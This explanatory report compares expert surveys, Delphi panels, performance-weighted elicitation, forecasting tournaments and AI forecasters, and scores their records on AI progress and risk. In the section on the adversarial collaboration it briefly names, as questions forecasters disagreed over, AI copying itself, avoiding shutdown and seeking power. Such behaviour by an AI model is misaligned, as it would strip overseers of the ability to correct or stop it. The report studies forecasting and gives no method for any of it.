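SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, has used IDEA to estimate how much AI helps cybercriminals. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour pilot in which experts estimated the chance that a criminal group would succeed in creating malware with the help of a language model. The organisers told them that the chance without such help was 25%, then asked five versions of the question. Each version named a harder puzzle, from a set of hacking puzzles, as the hardest task the model could solve.

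The organisers invited 20 people, of whom 11 accepted and seven answered every question. They excluded two experts who had misunderstood the question, which left five answers for the harder puzzles. Experts thought that models available in early 2025 raised the chance of success to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to 40–65%.

The experts worked in two separate groups. Their answers about the fourth puzzle show what discussion did to the spread.

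| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40%, 55%, 60% (average 52%) | 55%, 60%, 60% (average 58%) |
| Group B | 32%, 35% (average 34%) | 33%, 33% (average 33%) |

Estimates within each group converged, but the gap between the two groups' averages grew from 18 to 25 percentage points. Group A thought many criminals lack technical skill, so a capable model would help them a lot. Group B thought solving isolated puzzles is weak evidence of being able to do the messy work of building real malware. If the organisers had run only one group, they would have reported a narrow range and missed the most important disagreement. Five people are too few to show that discussion generally has this effect, but running two groups is an easy way to check for it.

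Discussion helped with at least one apparent misunderstanding. On the easiest puzzle, an expert who had first answered 75% changed to 30%, in line with everyone else. Some participants also felt drawn to raise their answer each time because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. Shuffling the puzzles would have reduced this effect.

A larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), followed in December 2025. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one type of attack before and after a discussion. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100% while the number of attackers can grow tenfold. The disagreement still matters because expected harm is the product of all these factors, so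 the least certain ones can have the largest effect on the total. The experts also disagreed more about the effects of more capable AI.

The researchers also used language models to simulate experts so that they could cover nine types of attack. The simulated experts gave probabilities similar to the human experts', but they expressed less uncertainty and often gave much lower estimates of quantities. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which proposes a way to evaluate simulated panels, cites an earlier study in which a language model's ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's. Seed questions could also test simulated experts, if the answers were not in the models' training data.

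Neither SaferAI study scored its experts on seed questions, so nobody knows which experts were well calibrated. Roughly three in four of the 320 experts in the 33 classical-model studies failed the calibration test, and there is no obvious reason to expect AI specialists to do better.

### What limits the method for AI risks

The classical model needs seed questions that resemble the target questions, and these are hard to find for harms that have never happened. The 2020 paper *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* cites Clemen's view that a study probably needs more than ten seed questions. Organisers could ask about the results of unpublished experiments, the number of AI-assisted frauds in a forthcoming police report, or the score of the next major model on a test of hacking skill. If policymakers don't believe that skill at such questions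 predicts skill at estimating the chance of losing control of AI, they will have good reason to reject the weights.

Yes-or-no questions about rare events don't solve the problem. Suppose organisers ask about ten independent events that each have a 1% chance of happening. There is a 90% chance that none happens, and then an expert who said 0.1% scores better than one who correctly said 1%.

The answers to seed questions about AI are also likely to be correlated, because many of them depend on the general pace of progress. If models improve faster than everyone expected, the true values will fall in the top interval on many questions. Calleo estimates that the 18 to 21 seed questions in three social-science studies carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If the ten questions in the worked example carried only as much information as five independent ones, the narrow-range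 expert's calibration score would rise from 0.002 to 0.06. Without a cut-off, that expert's weight would rise from 0.7% to about 16%.

It is also doubtful whether skill on seed questions carries over to target questions. Almost all the out-of-sample tests compare one set of seed questions with another, because the true answers to target questions rarely become known. Colson and Cooke note that researchers later learned these answers in only two of the first 45 studies and in none of the next 33. They also warn that predictive expertise may not exist where outcomes depend heavily on human behaviour. This warning probably applies to many AI risks, because the damage AI does will depend on what criminals, companies and governments choose to do.

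A good study also takes time and a skilled analyst. Cooke and colleagues advise against measuring uncertainty by mailing questionnaires to many experts, and prefer interviews or supervised meetings. Experts in a set of World Health Organization panels that worked remotely did worse than those in the mostly face-to-face studies, though the setting may not have been the reason. Most surveys of safety practitioners are online questionnaires that take minutes, so adding seed questions would make them a different and more expensive exercise.

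Test questions cannot be used to score value judgments, such as whether companies owe the public an outside audit. If a ministry applied performance weights to statements about what companies should do, it would give good forecasters more influence on moral questions. It could instead weight only the estimates of how likely a harm is and how much a safeguard would reduce it, and count all experts equally on the value judgments.

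## How accurate have forecasting tournaments and panels been about AI?

A forecasting tournament scores people on the questions of interest themselves, whereas the classical model scores experts on test questions. Tournament questions must therefore be about events with a deadline. A survey question about whether AI threatens banks might become a tournament question about whether losses to fraud at British banks will exceed £2 billion in 2027, according to a named official report. Entrants give probabilities and can usually revise them as news arrives. The organisers combine the answers into a group forecast, often by taking the median, and score both the individuals and the group when the outcome is clear.

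Most superforecasters come from the Good Judgment Project, a team of researchers and volunteers in a geopolitical forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011. Most earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of that tournament, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Later research found that they stayed accurate over several years, which luck alone would not explain.

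That record is mostly about geopolitics. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts from forecasting platforms, covering a wider range of subjects. It found that collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. The results so far suggest that AI progress may be another exception.

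### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. They last revised their forecasts a month before the release of ChatGPT.

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress, and that the superforecasters had underestimated it by more.

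| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

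How strongly this favours the experts depends on how closely the four outcomes were connected. If they were independent, the experts' probabilities multiply to about one in 500 and the superforecasters' to about one in 32,000, which favours the experts by 65 to one. But all four depended on how fast AI models improved. If an Olympiad gold guaranteed the other three results, the comparison is between the experts' 8.6% and the superforecasters' 2.3%, which favours the experts by less than four to one.

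All four outcomes also happened, so comparing forecasts on them favors whoever gave the higher probabilities. Someone who answered 90% to everything would have won easily. Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance from the 50th to the 57th percentile, and was not statistically significant.

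Forecasts about climate technology help explain why the experts did better than the superforecasters on AI but only tied with them overall. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the experts had expected 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. A ministry that decided to trust specialists because of their AI forecasts would have had a worse forecast for hydrogen.

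Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The rules are therefore harder to beat on average than at a turning point, when a government most needs a warning. Participants did far better than educated members of the public, whose scores were 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's.

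Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, several times the gap between experts and superforecasters. A ministry would have gained more by combining forecasts than by choosing between the two groups. But there was only weak evidence that even the medians were more accurate than predicting no change, and no evidence that they were more accurate than extrapolating the trend.

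### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

Experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and superforecasters' was 0.38%, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. Short-run accuracy didn't show whose estimate to trust, though this had been one hope for the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy with their views on various long-term risks and found correlations that were all close to zero.

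This result is weaker evidence than it may seem that accuracy and beliefs about risk are unrelated. Thirty-eight questions give a noisy measure of skill, which makes correlations harder to detect. Suppose that only a quarter of the variation in accuracy scores reflected real skill, and that the true correlation between skill and beliefs about risk was 0.3. The expected correlation between scores and beliefs would then be 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15, which is barely detectable with 169 people. Many of the resolved questions also had little to do with AI. So the scores give a minister no reason to prefer either the 3% or the 0.38% estimate.

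### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to work out why they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the institute's report on the project, calls this an adversarial collaboration. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were all experts, whom the organisers found through staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and through the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. The concerned group therefore represents worried experts better than experts in general.

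Participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate contributed little even to the concerned group's small shift. Three of the six who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap.

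The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

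A crux can matter a great deal to one person without settling the dispute. In an example from the project, someone who puts the risk at 25% sees a 20% chance of a certain event, and would lower the estimate to 6.2% if it happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. The two new estimates must average 25% when weighted by their probabilities, because anyone who expects to end up with a lower estimate should lower it now. But different questions would move each group. The concerned group cared most about research on aligning AI with human intentions, while the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power.

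Much of the disagreement was about timing. The concerned group and the sceptics both gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%.

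A small difference over a thousand years doesn't help a government choose this decade's budget. However, the sceptics were less complacent than readers might infer from the 0.12% figure. One thought policy should be the same whether the chance of losing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%.

### LEAP: a panel that answers repeatedly

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the institute started in June 2025, combines features of a survey and a tournament. Its members answer regular surveys about what will happen by specific dates, so the institute can score their forecasts and see whether they change their minds. Murphy and colleagues recruited 339 experts of the kind policymakers consult, including highly cited scientists, economists, technical staff at frontier AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Experts spent a median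 of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, four times the median for the 2023 survey of AGI safety practices.

In those waves, experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, and where they differed, experts tended to expect more progress. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists also gave similar answers. The median expert expected much slower progress than the heads of leading AI companies. Individuals disagreed widely, though. Differences between experts accounted for 51% of the total variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other 49%. A published median doesn't show either source of variation.

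Members have since come to expect more from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the results of asking them again, in April and May 2026, about AI's impact by 2040. On the ten-level scale, 8 means the technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 the technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups. These means include only people who answered both times, so new members can't explain the shift.

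### LEAP's forecasts against events

The institute has checked individual LEAP forecasts, but it doesn't appear to have published an accuracy report for the whole panel. Most questions concern 2030 or later. The early results mainly show AI progressing faster than the panel's median forecasts.

One question was about METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task that a model can complete with 80% success, measured by the hours a human expert would need. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR credited a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with 3 hours and 6 minutes, which exceeded the public's year-end forecast and was 18 minutes short of the experts'. Late respondents might have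 seen this result.

AI results passed the panel's forecast for hard programming problems even sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) test to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that the model had solved five of 15 problems, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. With so few problems, an approximate 95% interval for the model's underlying success rate runs from 12% to 62%. The 2026 forecast was still too low as the question defined it, but the result is weak evidence that AI made four years' progress in a few weeks.

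The most striking case is mathematics. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts in August and September 2025 how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems. The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution found by its AI agents to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow (Live Science, September 2026).

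The solution is consistent with a forecast of 60%, since an event with a 60% chance should happen more often than not. It favours the quarter of experts who said more than 81% over the quarter who said less than 30%, because the first group gave it at least 2.7 times the probability that the second did.

The date of the solution is more informative than the fact that a problem was solved. Suppose an expert who said 60% thought that a problem, if still unsolved, was equally likely to be solved in each of the 15 years. The chance for the first year is then 1 − (1 − 0.6)^(1/15), or about 6%. The same calculation gives about 10% for an expert who said 81% and 2% for one who said 30%. Anyone who expected AI to keep improving would have given the first year an even lower chance. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that by summer 2026, the best human and AI forecasters were giving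 only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the problems that year.

A single surprising outcome cannot show that a forecaster is badly calibrated. Several surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, but the ones here all depend on the pace of AI, so they count for less than independent surprises would.

Some forecasters have also overestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, experts had underestimated it less, and AI company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked their own scenario of very fast progress and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised that estimate to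 about 75% in July 2026. At 75%, progress that the scenario predicted would take a year takes 16 months.

Test results can also rise faster than practical usefulness. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of METR's 80% time horizon, extrapolated from other test scores, with figures OpenAI and Google reported from their internal work. The estimates were 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' figures. A panel could therefore greatly underestimate test scores and still be right about jobs or economic growth.

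Whether a forecast counts as accurate also depends on exactly how its question is defined. In the ninth wave, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI model's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this because the models had already been released. The rule is clear and fair to the forecasters, but a minister who wants to know whether governments would intervene might well count the suspension.

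In the same wave, experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. For someone who accepts both estimates, moving 20 percentage points of probability from the slow scenario to the rapid one adds 1.6 points to the risk. Underestimating the pace of AI can therefore lead to underestimating the danger, but the early results can't show whether 2% and 10% are reasonable. LEAP's published figures also don't give the probability of each scenario, because the question about the scenarios asked what share of the panel's votes each was expected to receive.

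### Forecasts of AI-enabled biological risk

One of the few scored forecasts about AI's effect on a dangerous skill concerns biological risk. Active Site, a non-profit, ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, while the other could also use language models from mid-2025, some without their usual biosecurity safeguards. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three tasks.

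| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters' median | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual percentages match five of 76 novices and four of 77, so the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit from the models. It was still large enough to count against the median forecast, because an approximate 95% interval around 5.2% runs only from 1% to 13%. The differences between the groups of forecasters are less certain, because there were only 17 virologists and none of the tests comparing the groups was statistically significant at the 5% level.

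Superforecasters were the most mistaken group about AI's test scores in the XPT, but they came closest on how much the models would help novices in a laboratory. Both times, they expected less of AI than the other groups did. Test scores rose faster than they predicted, and the models helped novices even less than they predicted. Neither result is a good general reason to prefer one group's forecasts.

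Experts also underestimated AI's test scores in biology. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the median forecast among 46 experts was a 0.3% annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

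If that conditional forecast was reliable, estimates of the risk should have risen about fivefold once AI passed the test. Yet the 77 people Parry and colleagues surveyed later still gave a median of 0.3% for a similar outbreak in 2028. They were a different group, with more superforecasters, so the two results don't necessarily mean that anyone contradicted themselves. But a ministry that had planned to act once AI passed the test would have acted on an increase in risk that the later panel didn't forecast.

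After learning the trial's result, 65 people estimated the outbreak risk again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% overall, and from 0.18% to 0.10% among those who had predicted the trial best. As in the XPT, accuracy on a resolved question only weakly predicted views on a larger risk.

Conditional forecasts can also cover safeguards. In the 2025 study, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. These estimates are much closer to what a ministry needs than a rank for "biosecurity", though they have not yet been tested against outcomes.

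### AI as a forecaster

Human forecasters are slow and expensive, and AI systems may now match the best of them on some questions. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores AI systems on questions from prediction platforms and on questions that software generates from economic, conflict and similar data. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading one, from the company Cassi AI, was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on the platform questions. LEAP members had again expected this to happen later. The median superforecaster thought AI would beat the superforecasters' score by 2028, and the median expert thought it would do so by 2030.

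"Indistinguishable" means that the data cannot rule out equal accuracy, which is weaker than showing that accuracy is equal. The superforecasters had also answered only once, in 2024, while the AI systems answered newer questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* had raised this objection months earlier, and also argued that if enough systems enter, one will eventually pass the superforecasters' score by luck. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute acknowledges the problem with the old human scores and planned a new round for autumn 2026.

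On questions taken from forecasting platforms, ForecastBench shows entrants a recent market price or crowd forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that an entrant who repeated that figure would score about 71 on the benchmark's index, where answering 50% every time scores 50. The benchmark's own basic models scored 68 with the figure and 52 without it. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than repeating the figure, and none clearly did better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Most of the AI risks that worry a ministry have no informed market price to start from, so a good score on these questions is weak evidence of how well a system would judge those risks.

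The forecasting platform Metaculus compares humans and AI on the same new questions, so it doesn't rely on old human scores. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question. The humans had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. The latest lead is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), which implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way. The result is compatible with the institute's claim of parity, although humans took the top four places among individuals.

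AI systems also rank near the top in open contests. They held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup in August 2026, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but he compares such results to exhibition matches, which can't establish that AI equals the best human forecasters.

Conditional forecasts would be the most useful kind for AI systems to give a government, because software could cheaply compare hundreds of policies. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and that the institute is preparing a new test. Even a good conditional forecast may not show what a policy causes. If governments restrict AI mainly after serious accidents, restrictions will be associated with more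 accidents, even if they prevent some. To study this problem, the institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

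## Which method has the better record?

No method has a clearly better record on AI, mainly because researchers have rarely tried two of them on the same AI questions. The methods also produce different kinds of answers, and most of the answers that have been scored come from other fields.

| Method | What people give | Can it be scored? | How much has been scored | Result on AI questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
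| Plain survey of priorities | Agreement, ratings or picks | Almost never | Almost nothing | None |
| Plain survey of dates | Years or probabilities for stated achievements | Yes, once the dates pass | 32 milestones from 2016, judged in 2023 | About the right number of milestones, in a poor order |
| Delphi study | Estimates revised after seeing others' reasons | Only if the questions describe events | 16 comparisons with separate answers, of which Delphi won 12 | None yet: the main study's estimates run to 2030 |
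| Performance-weighted judgment | Ranges for quantities, plus answers to seed questions | Yes, on the seed questions | 49 panels, of which weighting won 42 | None yet |
| Tournament or repeated panel | Probabilities for events with deadlines | Yes | 38 of the XPT's 172 questions, and a few of LEAP's | Too low on AI test scores, too high on AI's help to laboratory novices |

Practitioners' priority rankings are in the top row because most of the ranked items don't describe events. The IAPS survey's tractability ratings are a partial exception. A funder could test them by spending $10 million on each of several research areas and seeing whether each one progressed, though this wouldn't test the survey's importance ratings.

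### The 2016 milestones

Plain surveys have a track record when they ask for dates. In 2016, AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, and Levermore (2023) compared the median answers with what AI had publicly achieved by February 2023. The survey counted a milestone as feasible if a leading laboratory could reach it within a year, so Levermore scored the forecasts for early 2022 and allowed laboratories one more year to do the work and announce it. He used only the answers of respondents who were given probabilities and filled in the years.

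| Experts' median chance by early 2022 | Reached | Not reached |
|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | Winning at poker | None |
| 50–89% | Grouping unfamiliar images, sorting long lists, answering simple factual questions | StarCraft, Angry Birds, beating novices at Atari games after 20 minutes' play, folding laundry |
| Below 50% | Showing a scene from a new angle, transcribing speech, writing simple Python code, answering open-ended questions, answering questions with no settled answer, explaining moves in games | 18 others |

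That makes four milestones on time, six early and four missed. The experts had expected about nine to arrive. Levermore counted ten, though he thought the true number could be between seven and 15 because many cases were debatable. The experts' Brier score was 0.21. It worsened to about 0.27 when Levermore made every date 1.5 times as distant, and to 0.29 when he brought every date closer by the same factor, so the experts had the overall pace roughly right.

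The experts were much less successful at telling the milestones apart. They scored 0.213, while someone who expected nine of the 32 to be reached but had no idea which, and so gave each a 28% chance, would have scored 0.216. Levermore rounded the experts' forecasts down to 10%, 50% or 90%, but this hardly hurt their score, because estimating the probabilities in between also gives 0.216.

Levermore tested whether the experts had the order right by shuffling their forecasts among the milestones. His shuffle scored 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that the experts knew which areas would advance fastest. But he tried only one shuffle, and the average over all possible shuffles is 0.27. About one in nine would do at least as well as the real forecasts. Another check is to compare each milestone that AI had reached with each one it hadn't. The experts had given the reached milestone the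 earlier date in 61% of these pairs, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing.

### The milestones by late 2026

Several later dates can now be judged too. The table uses combined forecasts from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* for 2016 and from Grace and colleagues for 2023. A milestone counts as reached if it has been publicly demonstrated or if something plainly harder has been achieved, since the question was about what a leading laboratory could do.

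| Milestone | Date with a 50% chance | Verdict | How judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 (2016 survey) | On time | General language models do this for most text in major languages |
| Writing a high-school history essay that earns high marks | 2026 (2016 survey) | Early | Chatbots could do this well before 2026 |
| Building a website that takes payments | By 2028 (2023 survey) | Early | Coding agents build such sites from written specifications |
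| Fine-tuning an open language model | By 2028 (2023 survey) | Early | By the end of 2025, AI had passed the expert baseline on a set of similar research problems |
| Matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 (2016 survey), by 2033 (2023 survey) | Early | AI has reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and solved a far harder problem, in the next row |
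| Solving a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2050 (2023 survey) | Early | OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 |
| Routinely choosing and proving theorems fit for top journals | 2059 (2016 survey), 2045 (2023 survey) | Undecided | AI has proved important theorems, but the milestone also requires it to choose them, and to do so routinely |
| Imitating a particular singer well enough to fool experienced listeners | 2027 (2016 survey), by 2028 (2023 survey) | Undecided | This needs a blind listening test |
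| Installing the wiring in a new house | 2040 (2023 survey) | Not due | No public demonstration |

The milestones reached early don't prove that the experts were too cautious about everything, because companies announce successes and rarely announce that a robot still can't do something. On the dates Levermore used, another 12 of the 2016 milestones were due by mid-2026, including assembling any LEGO set and mastering Go after only as many games as a human champion has played. Whether these have been met is best left undecided, because a laboratory that could do these things might have no reason to try.

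The forecasts in the last rows were also in the wrong order. Respondents in 2023 expected AI to wire a house ten years before it solved a Millennium-type problem, but AI solved such a problem first, 24 years earlier than they had forecast. A government using the survey to decide which professions to prepare for automation would have put electricians ahead of mathematicians.

Experts can also be mistaken about the present. Grace and colleagues kept every 2016 milestone in the later surveys, even those AI might already have reached. Of the 18 they compared with the 2016 forecasts, 15 had been given later dates. A reader commenting on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* complained that the 2022 respondents had put some milestones five years away that ChatGPT reached within months. The problem is partly technical, because the researchers fitted each answer with a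 curve that starts on the survey date, so the combined forecast always falls in the future, even for something AI has already done.

Clearer wording makes milestones easier to judge. A 2019 survey described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) asked when each milestone would be "achieved and made public", which anyone can check. If a question asks instead when a milestone will be "feasible", a forecaster can claim that a laboratory could have succeeded if it had tried.

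Even a clearer test can be disputed. One forecaster predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. By summer the forecaster had decided that the prediction had failed, but then found the case more ambiguous than expected (Planned Obsolescence, *Hurtling through 2026*, 2026).

### Good probabilities and good order

The 2016 experts were better at calibration than at putting milestones in the right order. These are separate skills, and a forecaster can have one without the other. In an invented example, two forecasters consider ten possible AI incidents, three of which happen the following year.

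| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance given to each incident that happened | 30% | 6% |
| Chance given to each of the other seven | 30% | 2% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.265 |
| Discrimination | 0 | 0.210 |
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.265 |

Anna is perfectly calibrated but can't say which incidents are more likely. Ben puts the three incidents that happened at the top of his list but gives each a very low probability. Although Anna has the better Brier score, a ministry that can afford to prevent only three incidents should use Ben's list. Anna's numbers would be more useful for deciding whether to spend anything at all.

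The rows of the table are related by a standard formula, in which b is the share of events that happen:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + b(1 − b)

Calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often the events assigned that probability happen. Discrimination measures how far those frequencies are from b, and can't exceed b(1 − b). Here b is 0.3, so the last term, b(1 − b), is 0.21 for both forecasters.

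If Ben had a long record of this kind, an analyst could raise his probabilities to match it without changing his order. No correction can produce an order from Anna's answers. Priority rankings resemble Ben's list, but they have no percentages and no record that would show whether to trust them.

For the 2016 milestones, the calibration error was only 0.018, but discrimination was also low, at 0.021 out of a possible 0.215. The poker milestone alone accounts for nearly three-quarters of it.

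### A scored survey of people worried about AI

The closest thing to a scored survey of safety practitioners is a questionnaire in which the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people to forecast AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that 421 people answered, mostly recruited through social media and a newsletter. Nearly three-quarters had worked in or studied AI, usually for five years or less. Three-quarters of respondents also saw more than a 10% chance that AI able to outperform people at every task would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

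| | Starting value given | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (expert baseline = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software faults | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Hacking puzzles | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| Very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
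| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Respondents forecast test scores well on the whole, but they underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern threefold. An outdated starting figure explains part of the revenue error. The companies' revenue rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. If respondents had applied the same growth to that figure, they would have forecast about $22 billion, still far too low.

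Three yes-or-no questions concerned OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the rating for cyberattacks would rise, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose, which gives a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to judge the respondents' accuracy.

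Respondents who expected AI to surpass people by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Respondents overestimated AI's progress on a test of fixing software faults, and so did the fast-progress scenario AI 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that they had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. For a ministry, the errors about revenue and public opinion matter more, because priority rankings depend on judgments about AI's effects on society as well as its test scores.

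### Several methods on the same questions

The fairest way to compare methods is to randomly assign similar people to each and ask everyone the same questions. Graefe and Armstrong (2010) did this with 227 students in 44 groups, 11 per method, in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*. Members of a nominal group answer alone, discuss the question and then answer alone again. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay according to the true answer, so the price serves as the group's estimate.

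The groups estimated ten percentages, each with an earlier figure as a guide. For example, they estimated the share of Americans aged 65 and over in 2000, given that it was 4.1% in 1900.

| Method | Average error, in percentage points | Questions significantly better than meetings | Questions significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 | 2 | 0 |
| Nominal groups | 5.92 | 1 | 1 |
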